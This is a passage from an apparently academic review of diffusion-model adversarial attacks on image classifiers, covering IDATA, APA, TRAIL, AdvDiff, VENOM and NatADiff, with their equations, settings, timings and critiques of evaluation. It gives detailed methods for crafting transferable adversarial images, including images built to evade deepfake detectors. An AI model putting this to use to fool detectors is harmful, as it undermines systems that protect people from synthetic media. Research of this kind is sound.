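The case for saving memory depends on whether deeper inversion is worthwhile. *IDATA* tested several depths with an LPIPS limit of 0.14. Within that limit, transfer was best at 20 of 50 steps, where LPIPS was 0.13. Shallower inversions transferred less well, and at 24 steps LPIPS exceeded the limit.

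Twenty steps take the latent about 40% of the way to pure noise, compared with 25% for DiffAttack. HAM, the attack by Wang and colleagues that corrects the latent at every step, also goes 40% of the way. This agreement suggests that DiffAttack's 25% was too low, at least for attacks with better control of the image.

Constant memory would let IDATA invert through all 50 steps, but the photograph changes too much soon after the twentieth. At twenty steps, the version without reversible steps needs 37.9 GB, which fits on a large data-center GPU. The memory saving therefore lets an attacker use a cheaper GPU, but it doesn't make more steps usable. ACA had already gone all the way back to pure noise by leaving the denoising network out of its gradient.

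Other settings involved the same trade-off. Step sizes above 0.01 increased distortion a lot but barely improved the attack's success. A higher guidance scale raised LPIPS and left success about the same, whereas stronger guidance had improved transfer in DiffAttack.

### Sampling from a posterior: DiffAdvMAP

In *DiffAdvMAP*, Pan, Chen and Zhang (2025), a different team from SCA's, try to keep adversarial images natural through the way the attack combines its goals. They treat an adversarial image as a sample from a posterior distribution, which is the distribution of natural images given certain conditions. The diffusion model supplies the prior, which is how likely an image is to occur naturally. An adversarial constraint favors images that the classifier gets wrong, and a reconstruction constraint lets the attacker adapt the method to different settings. They report a better balance of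 image quality, flexibility and transfer than earlier unrestricted attacks. In a rerun for the IDATA paper, DiffAdvMAP's transfer was within three points of DiffAttack's with all four surrogates.

### Time and memory

Developers timed their attacks on different processors, so the figures below are only roughly comparable. They include times for Diff-PGD, the attack from *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability* (2023), which changes pixels within a bound and uses a diffusion model to keep the result realistic.

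| Attack | Seconds per image | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM (pixel attack) | 0.2 | RTX 3090 |
| PI-FGSM (pixel attack) | 0.6 | RTX 3090 |
| S²I-FGSM (pixel attack) | 5.5 | RTX 3090 |
| Natural Color Fool | 18.6 | RTX 3090 |
| Natural Color Fool | 10.5 | A100 |
| DiffAttack | 29.9 | RTX 3090 |
| Diff-PGD | about 7 | RTX A6000 |
| SCA | 9.9 | A100 |
| ACA | 125.3 | A100 |

Most pixel attacks take under a second. However, PerC-AL, which is based on perceived color difference and uses no diffusion model, took 44.8 seconds on the RTX 3090, longer than DiffAttack.

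Natural Color Fool appears in both sets of timings and ran 1.8 times as fast on the A100, which allows a rough conversion between them. If DiffAttack sped up by the same factor, it would take about 17 seconds on the A100, and SCA would be less than twice as fast. That is a much smaller advantage than SCA's 13-fold lead over ACA.

*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* timed several attacks on the same L40 and RTX Pro 6000 processors in November 2026. Its attack was 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as DiffAttack and 4.5 to 11.1 times as fast as a group that included ACA and APA. DiffAttack is therefore among the quicker diffusion attacks, roughly 2.5 to 6.5 times as fast as that group. The paper's attack needs up to 720 queries to the target per image in its main configuration.

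The two kinds of attack differ more in memory use. On the RTX 3090, the pixel attacks used 0.3 to 0.4 GB and DiffAttack used 14.1 GB for five denoising steps. IDATA used slightly less, 13.1 GB for 20 steps, on a processor that the paper does not name.

The *IDATA* paper gives no run times, but the attack is probably slower than DiffAttack. It makes two predictions at each of 20 steps in each of 20 rounds, for a total of 800 network calls, and rebuilding the states adds at least 800 more. DiffAttack makes about 600 calls, including those for guidance and for the unaltered copy it runs for comparison.

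## Adapting the diffusion model to each image: APA and TRAIL

DiffAttack, ACA and IDATA search for a better latent without changing the diffusion network's weights. They also combine the attacker's aims in one weighted sum.

Two attacks from 2025 tune the diffusion model itself to each image. *TRAIL*, released in May, argues that a frozen model has learned the wrong distribution of images for an attacker. Jiang and colleagues released APA in June and presented it at NeurIPS that year. It responds to the conflict between likeness and attack strength. TRAIL still uses a weighted sum of losses, so the argument for tuning the model is separate from the argument against weighted losses.

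### The conflict between likeness and attack strength

APA stands for Adversary Preferences Alignment. Developers often tune image generators with a reward that reflects human preferences, such as for attractive pictures. Jiang and colleagues treat the attacker as a user with two preferences: the new image should look like the photograph, and classifiers should get it wrong. It is easy to satisfy the second by ignoring the first, since a picture of a dog that has lost most of its dog-like features will fool nearly any classifier. They call this reward hacking, which means raising a score in a way its designer did not intend.

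A weighted sum permits such trades, as in ACA, which maximizes the surrogate's loss minus 0.1 times the distance from the photograph. A change that raises the loss by 2 improves the total even if it moves the image 15 units further away. A large enough weight on the distance would prevent this, but it would also rule out changes that a viewer would have accepted.

Jiang and colleagues address this by pursuing the two preferences one after the other. Each stage of APA uses a differentiable reward. They also considered learning from ranked pairs of images, but saw no way to collect reliable examples because small changes to a latent alter the picture so unpredictably.

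### Stage one: fitting the network to the photograph

The first stage tunes a LoRA, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen network, without using a classifier. A LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix in the network. For a 640 × 640 matrix, a rank-8 LoRA has 10,240 adjustable numbers, compared with 409,600 in the full matrix. Jiang and colleagues chose this over tuning the whole network because full tuning is slow, can lower image quality and can make the network forget what it learned.

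The obvious reward would be the similarity between the photograph and the fully denoised image, but each update would then need a complete denoising run. APA uses the network's ordinary training objective on this one photograph:

$$R_s(\Delta\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(z_t, t, C)\big\|^2$$

Here $\Delta\theta$ is the LoRA. The attacker adds random noise to the photograph's latent, has the network predict that noise, and adjusts the LoRA to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the network tends to denoise a range of noised latents back toward the photograph.

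The attacker wants this tolerance because the second stage will disturb the starting noise. In Jiang and colleagues' sample pictures, random or adversarial changes to the noise altered the image much less after the tuning. The tuning alone causes few errors. Classifiers misclassified 7.6% of the regenerated photographs, compared with 6.8% of the originals.

### Stage two: feedback along the denoising path

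The attacker now inverts the photograph and runs a ten-round search with momentum and a step size of 0.04, as in ACA. The reward is the surrogate's cross-entropy on the correct label, with no penalty for changing the picture. The two stages are separate programs in deep-kaixun's *APA* code repository.

Feedback reaches the latent in two ways. The first is to pass the gradient from the finished image back to the starting noise, using either ACA's skip gradient or the true gradient. The second is to apply feedback during denoising. Jiang and colleagues reason that early steps shape the structure and late steps the detail, so a single signal from the finished image may not suit either.

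At a guided step, the surrogate needs something cleaner than the noised latent $z_t$, because classifiers learn from clean images. APA takes DDIM's estimate $\hat z_0$ of the clean latent and blends it with the photograph's own latent $z_0$:

$$z^{\text{in}}_t = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\; z_0 + \big(1-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\big)\,\hat z_0$$

APA gives the photograph more weight at noisier steps, where the estimate is less reliable. It guides only the last ten steps, which in a 50-step run begin near timestep 200. The two latents have about equal weight at that point, and by the end the estimate has nearly all the weight.

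The attacker decodes the blend, computes the surrogate's gradient, adds it to a running total $m_t$, and shifts the network's noise prediction:

$$\epsilon_\theta \leftarrow \epsilon_\theta - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\mathrm{sign}(m_t)$$

DDIM subtracts predicted noise, so lowering the prediction along the gradient pushes the clean estimate in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss.

To limit overfitting to the surrogate, APA averages each intermediate estimate with the finished image, pixel by pixel, and applies random padding, resizing and brightness changes. The search follows the average gradient over these versions, so a change that works on only one of them has little influence. Jiang and colleagues call this diffusion augmentation, although random resizing and padding are also standard in pixel attacks.

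### APA's transfer and where it comes from

The main experiment uses the 1,000 ImageNet-Compatible photographs and the same ten classifiers as the ACA paper. The baselines are five older unrestricted attacks, a momentum version of Diff-PGD, and ACA, but not DiffAttack. The table gives average success on the nine unseen classifiers.

| Surrogate | ACA | APA, skip gradient | APA, true gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
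| MobileViT-S | 56.9% | 65.9% | 77.5% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 54.4% | 72.1% | 87.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 59.5% | 75.3% | 88.0% |
| ViT-B | 58.7% | 66.2% | 74.8% |

APA leads ACA by 12.5 points on average with the skip gradient and by 24.4 with the true gradient, but its results vary more across target models than ACA's. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and the true gradient, APA fooled the closely related ResNet-152 on 98.4% of images and the transformer Swin-B on 63.8%. The skip-gradient version fooled Swin-B on 45.7%, below ACA's 51.9%.

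An ablation with ResNet-50 shows which parts of the second stage produce the gains.

| Guidance at each step | Diffusion augmentation | Gradient | Success on surrogate | Success on unseen classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | skip | 96.8% | 48.3% |
| yes | no | skip | 99.7% | 54.9% |
| no | yes | skip | 92.1% | 62.4% |
| yes | yes | skip | 99.6% | 75.3% |
| yes | yes | true | 99.7% | 88.0% |

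The first row is the closest to ACA with a tuned network, and it transfers 11 points worse than ACA. So fitting the network to the photograph probably weakens the attack, as one would expect when the network is trained to return the same picture. APA more than makes up the difference with augmentation, guidance and a better gradient, none of which requires a LoRA. The ablation doesn't separate the intermediate estimates from the random resizing and padding, so ordinary augmentation may account for some of the gain from "diffusion augmentation".

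APA can also change the noise more than ACA can. ACA lets each entry change by at most 0.1, while APA allows 0.4, which its ten steps of 0.04 can only just reach. For a latent of ACA's size, this means the change can have a length of up to 51.2 instead of 12.8. A change of length 51.2 that is unrelated to the original noise lengthens the noise from about 128 to 138, far outside the ordinary variation of 0.7. The limit does not apply to the guidance, which changes the result further at each step.

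The LoRA probably helps keep the image close to the original under this rougher treatment. With ResNet-50, true-gradient APA had an LPIPS of 0.23, compared with ACA's 0.37, despite the larger allowance. But this version also used ten inversion steps instead of 50. Jiang and colleagues say the 50-step version uses the "entire" inversion, which suggests that the ten steps go only part of the way back to noise, and a shallower inversion would also help preserve the image. The skip-gradient version is better evidence for the LoRA, since it inverts all the way and still had an LPIPS of 0.25.

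Another version of APA changes the prompt embedding instead of the latent. It reached 62.1% on unseen classifiers with an LPIPS of 0.09, matching ACA's transfer while staying much closer to the photograph. This is surprising because changes to the text embedding hardly transferred in DiffAttack's trial. If the prompt version keeps APA's guidance during denoising, that guidance still alters the latents directly and may account for much of the transfer.

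### One stage against two

The most direct test of the central claim compares APA with a one-stage version. Jiang and colleagues removed the LoRA stage and penalized the attack reward by $\lambda$ times the distance between the original and final latents. As they raised $\lambda$, success on unseen classifiers fell and structural similarity (SSIM) rose. SSIM compares local patterns of brightness and contrast in two images, and identical images score 1. The two-stage version, with the skip gradient, achieved a better combination of success and SSIM.

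They interpret the falling curve as reward hacking, but any two competing aims will produce such a curve, even if the search exploits no flaw in the reward. The two-stage version's better combination of the two aims is stronger evidence, but the one-stage version lacks both the separation of the aims and the tuned network. A run that first fitted the LoRA and then attacked with a weighted penalty would test whether the separation matters.

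The conflict between attack strength and image quality remains in the second stage. When Jiang and colleagues guided more of the denoising steps, the attack became stronger but the images became worse. They settled on ten steps as a compromise, so the number of guided steps helps set the balance, as a loss weight does in other attacks.

Later attacks with frozen networks also suggest that a weighted sum need not fail. *IDATA* uses a weighted sum, and with Swin-B as the surrogate, its average success on unseen classifiers was 65.0%, compared with 61.2% for DiffAttack. Its LPIPS was also slightly lower, at 0.128 against 0.138. HAM, the attack by Wang and colleagues, also improved on DiffAttack with frozen networks. Neither attack's reported transfer is as high as APA's, but the experiments differ in their target classifiers and in how far they let the image change. *IDATA* reran ACA, DiffAttack,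 DiffAdvMAP and the text-guided attack VENOM, but not APA or TRAIL.

### Adding standard transfer techniques to a frozen network

If much of APA's gain comes from augmentation and better gradients, an attacker might get it without modifying the diffusion model. *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization*, also from June 2025, takes this approach. It argues that attacks such as DiffAttack are hard to combine with the methods that help pixel attacks transfer. These attacks also depend on the diffusion model recognizing the labeled object, which helps little against deepfake detectors, which classify images as real or synthetic.

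The framework keeps the restoration of the image as separate from the attack as it can. Qwen, a language model that also takes images, describes the picture, and this caption guides the denoising at a scale of 1. The attacker inverts the image for one or two of 20 steps and perturbs the resulting latent. Each round then has four parts:

1. Denoise and decode the latent.
2. Apply random flips, crops, rotations and dropped color channels to the image.
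3. Add up the losses of several surrogates with equal weights.
4. Update the latent with MI-FGSM, the momentum method from pixel attacks.

Any of the last three parts can be replaced with another technique, since none depends on the diffusion model's attention maps. The limit on the change starts at 0.05 and rises in steps of 0.02 to at most 0.3, so that easily attacked images change less.

This separates the mechanisms but not the objectives, because the loss still includes a weighted penalty on absolute differences from the original. The framework therefore does not test APA's argument. The inversion is also so shallow that noise makes up only about 5% of the latent's variance after one step and 10% after two. The diffusion model therefore has little noise to remove, and much of the effect may come from perturbing the autoencoder's latent.

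The framework won a 2025 ACM Multimedia competition on attacking deepfake detectors, in which 13 teams competed. All the images were synthetic, and each time a detector classified an altered image as real, the team earned the SSIM between that image and the original. The winning total was 2,740, about 1% higher than the runner-up's 2,709. People often can't tell whether a face is synthetic, so likeness to the original has to replace the usual test of whether viewers still see the right class.

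In a separate test of transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the framework succeeded on 100% of images at an SSIM of 0.78. An unnamed "traditional" attack succeeded on 15.4% at nearly the same SSIM (0.79) with a pixel bound of 8/255, and on 43.4% at an SSIM of 0.60 with a bound of 16/255. However, the paper has no ablation that removes the diffusion model, the augmentation or any other component. The same techniques might have done as well on the autoencoder's latent alone, or even on pixels.

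### TRAIL and the distribution-shift argument

*TRAIL* aims to generate images that look like the photograph but contain features that mislead classifiers. A diffusion model learns from natural images, in which such features are presumably rare, so the images it tends to generate differ from the ones an attacker needs. TRAIL calls this difference a distribution shift and reduces it by changing the diffusion model. ACA's manifold argument, however, is that the frozen model's tendency to generate natural images keeps the attack realistic. Training the model to mislead classifiers may weaken that safeguard.

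TRAIL borrows its procedure from test-time adaptation, in which a model's weights change to suit the input at hand. In each of 100 rounds, the network generates an image $x'$ from the photograph $x$, and the attacker computes a weighted sum of two losses:

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \log p(y \mid x'), \qquad L_{\text{dis}} = \tfrac{1}{N}\,\|x - x'\|_F$$

Here $p(y \mid x')$ is the probability that the surrogate gives the correct label, and $N$ is the number of pixels. The gradient of the sum passes back through a single denoising step and updates the weights of the denoising network. Each update therefore trains the network both to keep the image close to the photograph and to make the surrogate misclassify it, whereas APA fits its LoRA to the photograph before using a classifier.

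The adapted network then produces the final image by repeatedly adding and removing noise, while the two losses continue to guide the result. The attack can therefore act on both the network's weights and the generation process.

Two of TRAIL's printed loss formulas don't match their descriptions. The text describes the adversarial loss as negative cross-entropy, but the formula is ordinary cross-entropy, and minimizing that would make the surrogate more accurate. The version above uses the sign the text describes. The text also describes the distance loss as mean squared error, but the formula does not square the norm. For a 224 × 224 image whose color values each differ by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the formula gives about 0.0008, whereas the mean squared error would be 0.01. Anyone reimplementing TRAIL would need to know which version of the distance loss goes with the chosen loss weight.

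*TRAIL* reports better transfer than earlier attacks and attributes it to the reduced distribution shift. Its only ablation varies how much noise the attacker adds before denoising and measures the effect on SSIM, which doesn't test that explanation. A proper test would need a run with frozen weights and the same losses, number of rounds and guided generation. If images from that run transferred as well, the reduced distribution shift would not explain the improvement.

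### The cost of tuning, and the missing controls

The diffusion model has to be tuned separately for each photograph. APA therefore adds a training stage before an attack that is already slow, and each guided step needs a gradient from the surrogate. In the timings from November 2026, APA falls in the same slow group as ACA.

TRAIL's 100 rounds ran on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. The paper claims that the attack takes no longer than ACA or DiffAttack but gives no timings. The claim is plausible because each update goes back through one denoising step, compared with five in DiffAttack. Memory is a tighter constraint. Stable Diffusion 1.5's denoising network has about 860 million weights. Tuning all of them in single precision with Adam, an optimizer that keeps two running averages per weight, would take nearly 14 GB, not counting the network's internal values,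 and tuning a LoRA instead avoids most of that.

Extra optimization could explain part of TRAIL's advantage. TRAIL runs for more than three times as many rounds as DiffAttack, which became stronger with more updates. It also adjusts far more values than the 16,384 in ACA's noise, so it has more ways to fool the surrogate, though not necessarily other classifiers.

The number of rounds cannot explain APA's gain, since ACA also uses ten, and the LoRA stage on its own seems to lower transfer. The gain more likely comes from the larger allowance, the augmentation, the guidance and the true gradient. One could test this by running ACA on its frozen network with all four and comparing the two attacks at the same LPIPS.

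## Starting from random noise instead of a real image

APA and TRAIL are designed to keep an altered image close to the original photograph. Other researchers start from random noise instead. They choose a class and steer the denoising until a classifier gives the finished image a different label. Each new noise sample produces a new image, so an attacker can make as many adversarial images as they like.

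An image generated from noise has no source photograph, so nobody has checked what it shows. *VENOM* (Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao, 2025) counts an image as adversarial when the classifier's label differs from a human viewer's. The formal definition in *AdvDiff* instead compares the classifier's label with the class that the attacker asked the generator for. The two definitions agree only when the image shows the requested class.

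### How AdvDiff updates the starting noise

Dai, Liang and Xiao built AdvDiff on a latent diffusion model that takes an ImageNet class label instead of a text prompt. The attacker picks a true class $y$ and a wrong class $y_a$, draws the starting noise $z_T$, and uses the surrogate's gradient in two places.

The first is the denoising itself. At a guided step, the attacker shifts the predicted noise so that the latent moves toward the wrong class:

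$$\epsilon_\theta \leftarrow \epsilon_\theta - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{z_t}\log p_G(y_a \mid z_t)$$

Here $p_G(y_a \mid z_t)$ is the probability that the surrogate gives the wrong class, and $s$ sets the strength of the push. APA shifts the noise prediction similarly, but AdvDiff gives the surrogate the noisy image instead of a cleaner estimate, so the push has little effect in early steps.

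The second place is the starting noise. Once the image is finished, the attacker computes the gradient at the clean latent $z_0$, adds it to the noise that produced the image, and denoises again from the top:

$$z_T \leftarrow z_T + a\,\nabla_{z_0}\log p_G(y_a \mid z_0)$$

On ImageNet, Dai and colleagues set $a$ to 0.5 and run five rounds, keeping the latest image that the surrogate classifies as $y_a$. If an entry of the gradient is 0.3, the matching entry of the noise changes by 0.15 in that round.

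They derive this update from Bayes' rule. The attacker wants starting noise that is likely given the wrong label, and the rule gives

$$p(z_T \mid y_a) = p(z_T \mid z_0)\,\exp\big[\log p(y_a \mid z_T) - \log p(y_a \mid z_0)\big]$$

The derivation then replaces the difference in brackets with a linear approximation, $(z_T - z_0)\cdot g$, where $g$ is the gradient at $z_0$. The other factor, $p(z_T \mid z_0)$, is the Gaussian from the training formula, whose variance is close to 1 at the noisiest timestep. Multiplying a Gaussian by $\exp(g \cdot z_T)$ moves its mean by the variance times $g$, so the best starting noise shifts by roughly $g$.

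The straight-line step is hard to justify because the approximation is accurate only for nearby points, and $z_T$ is far from $z_0$. For a latent of ACA's size with entries of ordinary spread, the two are about 180 units apart, some 14 times the largest change that ACA allows. In practice, the update applies the gradient at the finished latent directly to the noise, as ACA's skip gradient does. So ACA, which starts from a photograph, and AdvDiff, which starts from random noise, rely on the same shortcut, although their designers justify it differently. AdvDiff lacks ACA's cap on the total change, and its images became visibly noisy with $a = 10$.

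The algorithm also differs from the derivation, which adds new noise to the finished image before shifting it. That would start each round from a new variation, but the algorithm keeps the old $z_T$, so each round revises the same picture.

The noise update seems to matter less than its prominence suggests, because Dai and colleagues found that guidance during denoising already fooled the surrogate at a high rate. More rounds of the update raised success but lowered image quality. With both mechanisms, AdvDiff fooled ResNet-50 on 99.8% of images, taking about 9 seconds per image. The attack transferred poorly, with success rates of 15% to 21% on ResNet-152, Inception-v3 and ViT-B. An untargeted version, which pushes away from $y$ instead of toward $y_a$, reached 36% to 52% on the same three models but worsened FID from 16.2 to 22.8.

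### AdvDiffuser, ScoreAdv and VENOM

AdvDiffuser (2023) adds projected-gradient-descent perturbations during sampling. Dai and colleagues reimplemented it and measured a 95.4% success rate on ResNet-50, while Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues rebuilt it on Stable Diffusion and measured 31.4%. Either figure may reflect the reimplementation more than the original method.

*ScoreAdv* keeps both of AdvDiff's mechanisms. It optimizes the probability of a chosen wrong class at each denoising step and through three rounds of updates to the starting noise. It also accepts an optional photograph. A saliency method called ScoreCAM produces a map $m$, with values from 0 to 1, of the regions that support the correct class. At each step the attacker noises the photograph to the current level and blends it in:

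$$x_{t-1} = (1-m)\,\tilde x_{t-1} + m\,x^{\text{ref}}_{t-1}$$

The photograph thus supplies most of the object and the generator supplies most of the surroundings, without inversion. With ResNet-50 as surrogate, ScoreAdv averaged 51.2% on nine unseen classifiers, compared with 49.7% for AdvDiff and 45.6% for DiffAttack. The lead over AdvDiff is within sampling error for 1,000 images. The experiments used ImageNet photographs and measured LPIPS, so they probably used the photograph option and are poor evidence about starting from noise alone.

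VENOM generates adversarial images from a text prompt. After each guided denoising step, it pushes the Stable Diffusion latent toward the wrong class, averaging each gradient with earlier ones. It stops pushing as soon as the decoded image fools the surrogate classifier, and resumes if further denoising undoes the error. This switching does the most to preserve image quality, reducing FID against unattacked generations from above 30 to about 15. VENOM fooled ResNet-50 on 99.2% of images made from random noise.

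VENOM can also start from a reference image instead of random noise, by inverting the image with DDIM and applying the same steering during denoising. In this mode, its untargeted version transferred from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 about as well as DiffAttack did (71.0% against 70.8%) but did worse on a vision transformer (40.6% against 50.4%).

### NatADiff and the mixing of two classes

Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, start from errors that classifiers make on unaltered photographs. These photographs often contain something typical of the wrong class. One classifier labeled a school bus beside snowbanks as a snowplow, for instance. NatADiff tries to produce such pictures by steering the generator toward a mixture of two classes. With $C_y$ for the prompt naming the true class and $C_{\text{both}}$ for a prompt such as "banana and burger", the predicted noise is

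$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(\varnothing) + (1-\mu)\,w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(C_y) - \epsilon_\theta(\varnothing)\big] + \mu\,\rho\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(C_{\text{both}}) - \epsilon_\theta(\varnothing)\big]$$

NatADiff sets both guidance scales, $w$ and $\rho$, to 7.5 and $\mu$ to 0.2, so the true class gets a weight of 6 and the joint prompt 1.5. It adds the surrogate's gradient toward the wrong class, averaged over transformed copies of the image. It also repeatedly re-noises and denoises the latent to repair damage. For untargeted attacks, it picks the wrong class whose name is closest to the true class's name in the CLIP text encoder's embedding space.

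The usual scores can improve even when some images no longer show only the right class. When Collins and colleagues raised $\mu$ from 0.2 to 0.5, average success rose from 56.8% to 69.5% and FID improved from 66.5 to 61.7. But when they looked at the images, they saw that some now contained objects from both the right and wrong classes, and that in others the wrong class had replaced the right one, and they kept $\mu$ at 0.2.

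### When the classifier is right

An inversion attack might change a photograph that a person has labeled "hot-air balloon" until a classifier labels it "parachute". Such an edit can also change the subject of the photograph, but the original is still available, so a viewer can compare the two and judge whether the second still shows a balloon.

Suppose an attack starts from noise with the prompt "hot-air balloon" and steers toward "parachute". The gradient steps favor any change that makes a parachute more likely, such as a flatter canopy, thin lines, or a person in a harness where the basket should be. At some point the image shows a parachute. The classifier's answer is then correct, but the attacker still counts a success because the "true" label was fixed before the image existed. If the classifier answers "parachute" for 60 of 100 such images, and 15 of those 60 really show parachutes,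 the reported success rate is 60%. Among the 85 images that show balloons, the rate is 45 out of 85, or 53%.

Even without an attack, a prompt can produce an image of the wrong thing. ImageNet's name for this class is just "balloon", which might equally produce party balloons. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues found that ResNet-50 correctly classified only 40% of unattacked Stable Diffusion images made from ImageNet labels. Accuracy rose to 72% after they discarded labels such as "drake" and "black widow", which have several meanings, and kept 466 of the 1,000.

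VENOM's filter is circular because it kept a label only if ResNet-50 recognized the image generated from it. A failed check could mean that the generator drew the wrong thing or that the classifier misread a good picture, which is the kind of error an attacker is looking for. Even after filtering, ResNet-50 got 28% of the images wrong before any attack, compared with the 6.8% average error on clean photographs in ACA's tests. If other classifiers err about as often, much of VENOM's transfer from random noise (50% on Inception-v3, 35% on a vision transformer) consists of errors they would have made without the attack.

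The same kind of search can also find failures in the generator itself. *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (2023) appends an adjustable token to the prompt "A photo of a [class]" and optimizes the token's embedding by projected gradient descent. SD-NAE, another attack that starts from noise, perturbs the text embedding to fool a classifier, but this could easily make the generator fail instead. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues judged nearly half the images from SD-NAE and AdvDiffuser invalid. They conclude that success on the surrogate is the only reliable measure unless people filter the images. This overstates its reliability, because if the generator draws a real parachute instead of the intended class, the surrogate's correct label of "parachute" still counts as a success.

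Two user studies found lower failure rates. Dai and colleagues asked 20 people to pick out handwritten digits that showed a different number from the intended one. The participants flagged 102 of 1,000 cases for AdvDiff and 425 for a GAN attack. Collins and colleagues showed 22 people 60 NatADiff images each. The participants reported the true class in 91% of cases, the wrong class in 7% and neither in 2%. The study covered only 148 easily recognized classes, so the failure rate over all 1,000 classes may be higher. The three percentages add up to 100%, so an image containing both objects may have been counted as showing the true class.

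### The two approaches compared

In an inversion attack, "content kept" means that the new picture shows what the photograph showed. Without a photograph, it can mean that the picture fits its prompt, or that it resembles the picture the same noise and prompt would have produced without steering. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues measured LPIPS against this unsteered picture and got 0.058 for VENOM, 0.076 for AdvDiff and 0.560 for SD-NAE. A low value shows only that steering changed little, so if the unsteered picture shows party balloons, the attacked one probably does too.

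The twin also makes the two approaches look more alike. Collins and colleagues argue that ordinary classifier guidance, as in AdvDiff, only slightly perturbs an image that the generator would have made without it. On this view, AdvDiff attacks a generated picture much as DiffAttack attacks a photograph, except that nobody has checked the generated picture's label. NatADiff's images differ from their twins much more than AdvDiff's do.

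LPIPS and structural similarity therefore need either a photograph or a twin as a reference, and scores from the two references can't be compared with each other. FID needs neither, but it can't detect a changed label, as the experiment with $\mu$ shows.

Starting from noise clearly allows more variety. An inversion attack on the ImageNet-Compatible dataset produces variations on 1,000 photographs, while a generator can keep producing images with new poses, backgrounds and lighting. The variety is still limited to the kinds of images the generator tends to produce, and steering generation more strongly reduces it. Variety also doesn't help with some tasks, such as testing a classifier on one particular photograph.

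Neither approach is clearly more efficient. Starting from noise skips inversion and any null-text optimization, but it may take several complete runs per image. ScoreAdv uses three rounds of 1,000 denoising steps each. Human checking may take more effort than the computation, since someone has to confirm what each generated image shows.

An inversion attack finds an error near a known image. If the classifier labeled the original correctly, whatever caused the mistake is in the difference between the two images. An attack that starts from noise finds an error somewhere in the generator's output, which may expose a weakness that no photograph in the test set would reveal. But it doesn't estimate how often such images occur in the world, and the cause is hard to isolate without a correctly classified original for comparison.

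Collins and colleagues claim that NatADiff's errors resemble natural ones. They measured FID, where lower means more similar, against ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that classifiers get wrong. With ResNet-50 as surrogate, targeted NatADiff scored 77.3, much better than the 92.4 of targeted AdvDiff-style guidance. But DiffAttack and ACA, which edit photographs, scored 76.8 and 77.9, so by this measure their images resemble natural errors about as closely. Untargeted NatADiff, which transfers better from this surrogate, scored 95.9, no better than the 94.7 of clean photographs.

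### Both kinds on the same classifiers

Collins and colleagues also ran both kinds of attack against the same nine classifiers. In the table, ResNet-50 is the surrogate, and the success rate is averaged over the other eight. "AdvDiff-style" is their reimplementation of AdvDiff, which leaves out the update to the starting noise.

| Attack | Starts from | Success on ResNet-50 | Success on eight unseen classifiers | FID against ImageNet | Seconds per image |
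|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | photograph | 92.5% | 41.6% | 64.1 | 14.2 |
| ACA | photograph | 78.8% | 49.6% | 65.0 | 96.8 |
| AdvDiff-style, untargeted | noise | 99.9% | 38.9% | 50.2 | 13.5 |
| NatADiff, untargeted | noise | 99.3% | 64.3% | 51.4 | 103.1 |

NatADiff leads on transfer by almost 15 points, and little of that lead comes from images that don't show their true class. Even if every image in which participants didn't see the true class had counted as a success, removing those images would lower NatADiff's success rate only from 64.3% to about 61%.

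A bigger problem is that Collins and colleagues don't report how often the classifiers got unattacked generated images wrong. For clean photographs, the average error rate was 5.7%. Their weakest steering run, which used the large transformer ViT-H as the surrogate, provides a rough substitute. In that run, the nine classifiers got 28.7% of 50 images wrong, but the images were still steered mildly toward a second class, so it isn't a clean control.

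If classifiers get 29% of generated images wrong before any attack, and no attack corrects an existing error, then NatADiff fooled them on an estimated 50% of the images they would otherwise have classified correctly. The estimates are about 47% for ACA, 38% for DiffAttack and 14% for AdvDiff-style guidance. They are sensitive to the starting error, and a value of 20% would raise NatADiff's estimate to 55%. Even so, most of NatADiff's lead over ACA could come from the generated images being harder to classify in the first place.

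The FID scores aren't comparable either. The clean photographs scored 58.0, worse than both sets of adversarial images made from noise, but this probably doesn't mean that those images look more natural than real photographs. Sample size may explain part of the difference, since FID runs high on small samples and the photograph dataset has only 1,000 images, while the team generated 2,000 per attack.

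## Whether the content is kept

An attack may change a correctly labelled photograph so much that the label no longer fits. Most papers on inversion attacks claim that the content is kept, but this claim has at least three different meanings, and the papers usually support all of them with the same few scores.

### Three different claims

A change is invisible if a viewer with both pictures side by side can't find it. An image looks natural if a viewer who has only the new picture takes it for an ordinary photograph. The class is kept if that viewer would still give the picture its original label, and whether the classifier has made a mistake depends only on this. An invisible change guarantees a natural look and the same class, at least if the original was a normal photograph. A visible change can preserve either one without the other. Turning a husky into a convincing wolf can leave the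 image looking natural but changes its class, while giving the husky purple fur keeps the class but makes the image look altered.

The DiffAttack paper's title describes the attack as imperceptible, and the *IDATA* team also claims imperceptibility. Chen and colleagues, who developed ACA, include all three properties in their criteria for an ideal attack. Pan and colleagues claim "semantic consistency" for SCA, by which they mean that the image keeps the meaning of the whole scene, including the surroundings, and not only its class. Jiang and colleagues want APA's images to differ from the originals only in small ways that don't affect meaning.

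The *SCOOTER* team wrote a more careful definition. It assumes that the original image $x$ has exactly one correct label and that the classifier gets it right. Let $h(x)$ be the label that most people would give an image $x$, let $r(x)$ be its average rating for how modified it looks, and let $\bar r$ be the average of these ratings over real images. The researchers choose a tolerance $\Delta$. An altered image $x'$ must then satisfy

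$$h(x') = h(x), \qquad |r(x') - \bar r| \le \Delta$$

and the classifier must disagree with the label that most people choose for $x'$. The team calls the second condition imperceptibility, but it concerns how the altered image looks on its own, so it is closer to the natural look described above. An attack may recolor the sky and still meet it. The comparison with real images matters because many ImageNet photographs are old, badly lit or low in resolution, and viewers may suspect those too.

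### What the scores measure

FID compares only whole sets of images, so it can't support any of the three claims for a particular picture.

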